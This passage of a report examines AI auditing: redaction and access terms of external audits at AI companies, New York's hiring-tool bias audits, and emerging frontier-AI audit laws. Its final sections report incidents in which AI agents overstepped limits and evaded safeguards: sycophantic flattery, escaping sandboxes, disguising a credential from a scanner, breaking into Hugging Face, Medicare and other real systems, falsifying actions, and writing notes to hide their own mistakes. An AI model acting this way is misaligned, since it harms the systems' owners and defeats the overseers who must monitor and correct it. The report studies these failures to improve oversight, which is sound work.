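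Mowshowitz seems right about the pledge, but a narrow assessment can still be good. Apollo could use the training data, intermediate versions of the model and records of what OpenAI changed to learn a lot about whether training encouraged covert misbehaviour, though not to judge OpenAI's safety practices as a whole.

Apollo's agreement also restricts how it can use interviews. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for two days, Apollo can report this only if it finds independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirms it. Otherwise, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee who is mistaken, but it also gives the company control over testimony that may be impossible to confirm any other way. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026)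 reports that Apollo must also send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI.

### The case for and against redaction

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts to METR's November report in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he thought that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He thought this would worsen the risks that concern METR.

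Companies also worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but such incidents might make a company hesitate to let confidential information leave its premises.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger. If a new training method has doubled the pace of research, the method is valuable to competitors and also explains why the risk is rising. When a company removes this detail from the report, readers have to rely on the auditor's judgement. McCandlish's argument for withholding information is strongest for technical details that would help a rival, and much weaker for a finding that the company broke its own rules.

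Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and a shorter version to the public. This would let someone other than the auditor check the evidence. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has another useful safeguard. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

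### Payment and the choice of auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. METR avoids this by refusing payment for its assessments, though it says companies give it free access to models and tokens to run them. It relies on donations, and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. It argues that evaluators need stable funding, which is fair, since few organisations could raise as much as METR. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people moving between audit and industry jobs. They also want research into other ways of paying for audits.

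Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent, because the company it audits can still decline to invite it back. METR took no fee for its Frontier Risk Report, yet it says that its need for good relationships with companies affected both the terms it offered and smaller decisions about what to include.

The right to choose the auditor may therefore matter more than payment. OpenAI and Anthropic both choose who examines them. They have good reasons to pick organisations they trust with secrets, and few others have the expertise, but they can also pass over their toughest critics. Goodfire had another possible conflict of interest. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined.

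Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose trustees help choose the company's board, could make some of these decisions. It can request an external review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

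### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

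Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI responds that all three fired researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and says it remains committed to outside evaluation. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

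OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its accusations, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. A company must be able to discipline staff who mishandle secrets, even if they do so while helping an auditor. But if employees don't know what the three did wrong, they may decide it is safest to tell auditors very little. The researchers say their former colleagues are already afraid to speak.

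An auditor can guard against this by asking for records as well as interviews, and by telling readers who chose the interviewees and whether a manager was present. In October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. OpenAI still selects the employees Apollo interviews under their agreement.

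## Audits against a law or standard

In a compliance audit, a law or published standard determines in advance what the auditor investigates, whereas auditors who work inside an AI company have to agree on this with the company. The compliance auditor compares a system or organisation with a written requirement, called a criterion, and reports whether it conformed within a stated scope and period.

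How much reassurance conformity provides depends on the criterion. Suppose a regulator required a named engineer to approve every change to the bank's payments software. An auditor who found an approval for every change from April to September could report full conformity. But the bank would also conform if its engineers approved changes without reading them, or if the agent could alter a shared library that the rule doesn't mention. Inferring safety from conformity also requires showing that systems meeting the criterion rarely cause harm, and that the audit covered the system in use.

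New York City's law on hiring software is the most useful example so far because outsiders have studied both the employers it covers and the agency that enforces it.

### Hiring tools in New York City

According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers and employment agencies may use an automated tool to help decide hiring or promotions only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public, and candidates receive notice (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*). The duty falls on the employer rather than the software vendor, although a vendor can arrange an audit that its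 customers share.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. The regulations printed with the law say that software does this only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight is therefore outside the law.

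The main result of the audit is a number called the impact ratio. To calculate it, the auditor finds each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward, and divides it by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool puts forward 120 of 400 applicants in one group and 60 of 300 in another:

120/400 = 30%

60/300 = 20%

20%/30% ≈ 0.67

An applicant from the less favoured group was two thirds as likely to go forward. The auditor repeats the calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

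American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. To reach 0.8, the tool in the example would have had to put forward 72 people from the less favoured group instead of 60. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to act on the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though someone could sue under ordinary discrimination law.

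The ratio is also imprecise. If these 700 people are a random sample of the applicants the tool will handle, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 0.87, so the true ratio could be on either side of 0.8. If the groups had 40 and 30 applicants instead of 400 and 300, putting forward two more people from the less favoured group would raise the ratio from 0.67 to 0.89.

### What the ratio leaves out

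The impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks good candidates. A program that chose people at random from a large pool would have a ratio close to 1 but would be useless to the employer. A low ratio also doesn't prove that a tool is unfair. If a job legally requires a licence that 30% of one group and 20% of another hold, a tool that checked licences perfectly would produce the 0.67 in the example. To distinguish these cases, an auditor would need to know which applicants were qualified, and the law doesn't require that information.

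The ratio may also fail to reflect how the employer uses the tool. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men, it will interview no women.

Combining data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a tool puts forward 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at one company, but 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at another. Across both companies, it puts forward 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, which gives a ratio of 1, even though the ratio is 0.5 at the company that favours men. The city's rules allow pooled audits, and an employer that has already used the tool can rely on one if it contributed its own data.

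The audit covers only sex and race or ethnicity, so a tool could reject nearly everyone over 50, or everyone with a speech impairment, without affecting the published figures. Wright and colleagues call it a disparate impact audit instead of using the law's term, "bias audit", because it measures only one kind of bias against a few groups.

Auditors also have enough discretion that two honest auditors could report different ratios for the same tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules largely let them decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from particular periods, as long as the published results disclose this.

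Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found problems with the data, the groups covered and the choice of metrics. They collected audits done under the law and built software to automate them. Their company sells auditing services, so it would probably benefit from broader requirements, but anyone can confirm several of these problems from the formula alone.

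The ratio still has some value because it is evidence about a real system's selections, while most of the evidence from AI companies concerns tests. An applicant or journalist who sees 0.67 has a reason to ask questions that nobody could have asked before.

### When no audit can be found

Wright and colleagues tested whether employers publish what the law requires. Their 155 student investigators searched for the documents of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 a notice about their use of such tools.

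The study can't establish whether the roughly 95% of employers without an audit report were breaking the law. An employer needs an audit only if it uses a tool that the law covers, and outsiders can't see whether it does. If 5% of the 391 employers used such tools, about 20 needed an audit, and 18 reports would mean nearly full compliance. If half of them did, about 196 needed one, and compliance would be about 9%. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where the absence of an audit doesn't reveal whether an employer has broken the law.

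If the students found no audit for an employer, the employer might not use hiring software, or it might use some but claim that a recruiter's opinion counts for just as much. It might also have posted an audit on a page the students missed, or it might be ignoring the law.

The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all of those that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be that even-handed, but an employer that receives a bad result can also stop using the tool, or reduce its weight so that the law no longer applies, and then need not publish the audit. If 100 employers commissioned audits and the 40 with the worst ratios did this, the public would see only the 60 better results.

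The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's report, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective". It criticised the agency's handling of complaints and its reviews of employers, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

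The 17 instances are potential violations, and one company may account for several, so they don't provide a violation rate. They are strong evidence that the agency's checks were poor, because a second review found so many more. The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Complaints don't help much in those cases, since applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but better reviews of websites will reach the same limit as the students did. To establish a violation, an inspector has to see how the employer makes decisions, for instance from the software's settings and a sample of past applications.

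Illinois uses a different criterion. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in a discriminatory way and required them to tell people when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Publishing a ratio doesn't satisfy that prohibition. But the ban does little unless someone detects the discrimination, so it would work better alongside a good audit than in place of one.

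### Certificates for management systems

A Local Law 144 audit measures what a tool did but does not cover how the employer runs it. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system rather than what a particular tool did. This system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures the organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation must assess the risks and likely effects of its AI, decide which controls it needs, check that they work, and correct what goes wrong.

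A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including the competence of their auditors. It can make certificates more comparable, but it adds no requirement about what an AI model may do.

If the supplier of the bank's coding agent is certified, the bank can infer that an outside auditor found a working procedure for, say, assessing the risk of each new model before release. The certificate doesn't show that the current model is unlikely to get past an approval gate, because neither standard sets a maximum failure rate or requires anyone to attack the gate. Two suppliers could both be certified even if one tolerates ten times as much risk as the other, provided each sets and manages its limits as the standard requires.

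The bank should also read the scope on the certificate, which might cover only one product or one office. Certificates normally last three years, with smaller checks in between, and a supplier could release ten models in that time at the pace that Gomez and colleagues cite. This matters less for a certificate than for a test result, because procedures change more slowly than models. A certificate could supply some of the evidence about procedures that reviewers found missing from DeepMind's safety case, but the rest of the case would still have to cover the model itself.

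### Rules for frontier developers

Governments have begun to write rules for outside checks on the developers of the most capable models. The rules differ in what the outsider has to conclude, and most let the developer set its own limits on risk.

| Rule | What the outsider must conclude | Access | Criterion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Results of tests on the model; no overall verdict | "Adequate" access to the model and information about it | The developer's own limits on severe risk | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
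| White House accord | Whether controls work as intended | Not specified | The company's own intentions | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer substantially complied | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Duties in the Act, including the developer's own safety framework | Law; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever a particular audit covers; no developer has to have one | No general right; the report must disclose gaps | State law and recognised industry standards | Law; criteria due by 2028, registration from 2029 |

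Of these, the EU code comes closest to requiring an outside test of the model itself. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce with fines since August 2026. Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to test models that could pose risks on a very large scale, and to have qualified, independent evaluators test them as well.

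A developer can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the new model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and couldn't appoint one. In that second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for similar models is sensible when little has changed, but the developer makes the comparison, and an outside test would be most useful where that comparison is wrong.

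The evaluators report what they found, and the developer uses criteria it wrote itself to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge that decision, which makes the code more demanding than a private promise. But if a developer says it had "external evaluation under the EU code", that doesn't mean an outsider judged its model safe.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It imposes no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document describes four layers of oversight: each company will run internal controls, have an internal team check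 them, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

The outside auditor's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the accord's wording as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But a control can operate as its designers intended and still be inadequate. For example, a gate might guard the payments folder but not the shared library. To catch this, the auditor would have to assess whether what the designers intended was good enough, which the accord doesn't require.

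The signatories also have no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, although they agreed to meet and develop shared standards. One company could satisfy the accord with a two-week review of its logs, and another with something like METR's work inside Anthropic. Readers will learn much more from OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors than from its signing of the accord.

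Under the accord, the outsider's findings go to a board committee, which is supposed to make sure that the company fixes any problems. This is useful because audits for the public often lack a recipient with the power to act. But the accord's description of the outsider's role does not require the company to publish the findings, so the public may never know whether it fixed the problems.

### Illinois: compliance with the company's own framework

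Illinois has gone further than any other state by requiring large AI developers to undergo a yearly outside audit under SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already passed laws on large AI developers, but neither requires such an audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

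Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires such a developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model could be dangerous, how it responds, and how it manages models that only its staff use. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

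The Act prescribes the subjects a developer's framework must cover but doesn't set the limits within it. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts at a simulated attack on a power grid. If a model succeeds in 45% of attempts and the developer releases it without those safeguards, the auditor can find full compliance with that promise. Someone other than the auditor would have to argue that the limit should have been 5%. Because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, lawyers may advise companies to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

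Auditors may be able to look beyond the framework, because the audit covers every duty in the same section of the Act. One of these duties is not to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made reasonably and in good faith. An Illinois auditor could therefore check whether a company's public account of its risks matches its internal evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

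The Act gives the auditor reasonably strong formal access rights, covering everything "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. But the company may require the auditor to read material on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. These limits could make it hard for the auditor to keep the evidence needed to support an opinion if someone later disputes it. The Act also doesn't expressly require the auditor to test a model.

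An audit may miss problems that employees are reluctant to disclose. The Act protects staff who work on serious safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor among these recipients. An employee who remembered the dismissals at OpenAI might reasonably want clearer protection before telling an auditor about a problem.

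Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as confidentiality allows. The Act gives state officials a right only to a redacted version. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The largest developers earn far more, so bad publicity may worry them more than the fine.

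The auditor's finding would also have limited use for the bank. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If an agent slipped a faulty change into the payments software and cost the bank $10 million, the loss would fall far below that threshold.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

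On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws concerning AI auditors. The text of SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write, by 1 January 2028, criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

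Earlier versions of the bill gave outside approval much more weight. The first would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved body had certified its model. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, and then removed it. Removing it seems wise while nobody knows how often such certificates would be wrong. Legal protection would also have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

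The definition of an audit changed too. An earlier draft defined it as a check of whether a system met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security under state law. The final text defines it as a review of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply. An auditor can do this narrower review with existing methods, whereas nobody can yet give a reliable opinion that a frontier model is safe in general. But a clean audit under the final definition will provide less information about the model.

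AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits of this kind, and they must meet rules on independence and competence (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The report must state its scope, results and limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access, which could include training records the company withheld. The auditor gives the report to the company, but the law doesn't require the company to publish it.

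These laws make more sense as preparation for later duties. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects more rules to follow and that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". If a future law requires audits, whoever writes it will still have to choose the criterion. California's register will only help to ensure that the auditor is competent.

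## What deployed systems have revealed

A test result, a safety case or an audit can only predict how an AI system will behave in use. Records of use show where those predictions went wrong. In the records from 2025 and 2026, AI companies and their testers were running most of the models internally rather than for customers, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. Several of these internal models still reached other people's websites and servers.

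### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before releasing it. The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions on maths, coding, conversation and personality. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while the rest kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the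 users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

The A/B test avoided the usual problems of transfer because real users were asking their own questions in the deployed product. But it failed on construct validity, because a thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train this version, so the trial partly measured the model on something it had been trained to maximise. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely without fixing either problem.

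The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have made the model sycophantic, an effect that testing each one separately could not have revealed.

OpenAI noticed the problem by watching early use and reading feedback. On the night of Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, and the next day it started restoring the old version. OpenAI has since promised to block a release over problems with a model's personality or honesty, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement.

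### Failures that took longer than the tests

In 2026 OpenAI gave some staff access to a model that was trained to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed.

In one case, OpenAI instructed the model to post its results from a public programming contest only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions asked for entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated computer meant to contain it, and then published its entry on GitHub. Earlier models had given up instead. OpenAI closed the entry quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it.

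In another case, a security scanner stopped the model from retrieving other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model disguised the credential it was using so that the scanner would miss it, and told the user it was doing so.

In these failures, test results did not predict behavior in deployment. A test that ends after 20 minutes can't show what a model does after being blocked for an hour. The rule of three doesn't help, because 10,000 clean short runs provide no evidence about long ones. OpenAI's controls had a similar gap because they checked one action at a time, while the harm came from a series of actions that each looked acceptable.

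OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may behave differently in a replay, so a replay without misbehaviour doesn't prove that the safeguards worked.

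OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026 and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. The same day, its investigators discovered that other OpenAI agents had broken into an outside company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and relied on a sandbox that it had tested and validated.

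The agents got past the sandbox through previously unknown flaws. They set up a message board and reached the internet. From 11 July, they took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks the agents couldn't do. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already got the expected answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

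Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, and staff connected it to the intrusion the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One OpenAI team had seen messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access, in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service. After repairing it, OpenAI resumed testing because the people leading the repair didn't know what the messages meant.

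OpenAI's validation had shown only that the sandbox withstood the attacks OpenAI had thought of. The message board also undermined the test scores, because runs aren't independent if agents share answers. OpenAI accepts that such communication can have this effect, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning text, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody had acted effectively on the signs from May.

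### What METR could establish

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work that OpenAI let the three outsiders do at its offices for METR. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and over 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

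The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring program worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. In at least 96 of the records, agents had falsified actions, though every case the investigators saw was a small trial.

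The way OpenAI selected the records affected what the investigators could conclude. On their first two visits they had about 285 records, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could not be used to estimate how often agents join an attack. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 records of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they attacked anything. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined the attack.

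The 90% figure describes only what agents did once they were in contact with the group. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents into the test, and most never found the board. If the total was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them, and that would be the risk from launching one more agent into the test.

Wijk and colleagues also checked how complete their data were by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the record of the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Few audits measure their coverage this way, and more should.

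The amount of text was a bigger problem because it forced the investigators to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often sided with the agent whose record they were reading. The investigators couldn't rule out that the analysts had misled them.

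OpenAI also limited the scope of the review. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. Wijk and colleagues give the official start as 26 June, but nearly all the records they reviewed date from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the agents' earlier behaviour in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of the safeguards or the company's repairs.

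According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would include running the models involved, reproducing the behaviour and searching the training data for similar incidents. The three investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the attack. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but it can't establish how training produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI has fixed it.

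### Tests that reached real systems

Outside evaluators had similar trouble that month. OpenAI (2026) describes two cases, both with some safeguards switched off.

The UK's AISI began a hacking exercise on 25 July in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, but didn't specify how they were allowed to use it. It later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the exercise. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. Sol used a credential that another agent had left exposed, opened accounts with outside companies, and made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet. There is no evidence that the server affected anyone. AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within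 about an hour.

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, meant to keep an exercise off the internet and told the models they had no access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. The fictional target's name happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the simulation.

In Irregular's case, the evaluator was wrong about the test conditions, which must be known before the result can be interpreted. The connection could also have contaminated the scores. The break-in is weak evidence about propensity, since the model didn't know it was attacking anyone. Evaluation awareness was harmful in an unusual way, because the model's correct belief that it was being tested led to harm to a real website.

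AISI's case is stronger evidence of a tendency to overstep, because Sol was dealing with real outside services. But the instructions were vague, so the case doesn't show what Sol would have done if AISI had clearly forbidden those actions.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records.

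Nobody noticed the breach at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tips from the public. Staff there opened the email about a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened.

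At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

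The assumption that OpenAI or the victim would notice if an agent broke into a real system proved wrong. Throughout July, an honest count of known break-ins by OpenAI's agents at government agencies could have been zero. OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents and was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data.

### What incident records can establish

A single well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen and often reveals a cause that nobody had thought to test for, but it doesn't show how common the failure is. In September 2026, OpenAI published six more incidents alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It warned that the incidents don't reflect how often its models misbehave, as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes.

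Calculating a rate from a count requires the total number of uses, which one of the six reports provides. During long tasks, models summarize their work so that they can continue later, and some of these summaries included instructions to hide the model's mistakes. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% while training GPT-6 Astra.

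The later model looks eight times better, but a monitor counts only what it catches. Suppose it caught 80% of the bad summaries from Sol but only 10% of those from Astra, because Astra worded them more subtly. The true rates would then be

2.15% / 0.8 ≈ 2.7%

0.27% / 0.1 = 2.7%

and there would have been no improvement at all. To interpret the fall, a reader needs to know how often the monitor misses each model's bad summaries.

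To estimate how much its monitoring misses, the bank could have two reviewers separately search the agent's logs for attempts to bypass the gate. Suppose one finds 40 attempts, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 40, so probably finds about half of all attempts, which suggests a total of 30 / 0.5 = 60. Together they found 50 different attempts, so about ten remain undetected. The estimate will be too low if some attempts look so ordinary that neither reviewer could spot them.

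How long failures go unnoticed also matters, because other people may suffer from them in the meantime.

| Failure | Began | Recognised | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 days |
| Agents leaving AISI's exercise | 25 July 2026 or later | 28 July | Up to 3 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | OpenAI traced it on 20 July | 9 days |
| Internal model using exposed access keys it found online | 15 May 2026 | 25 May | 10 days |
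| Unreleased model telling itself to ignore developers' instructions | 18 July 2026 | 9 August | 22 days |
| Medicare breach | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |

Failures that nobody has found yet can't appear in the table, so the typical delay is probably longer than these figures suggest.

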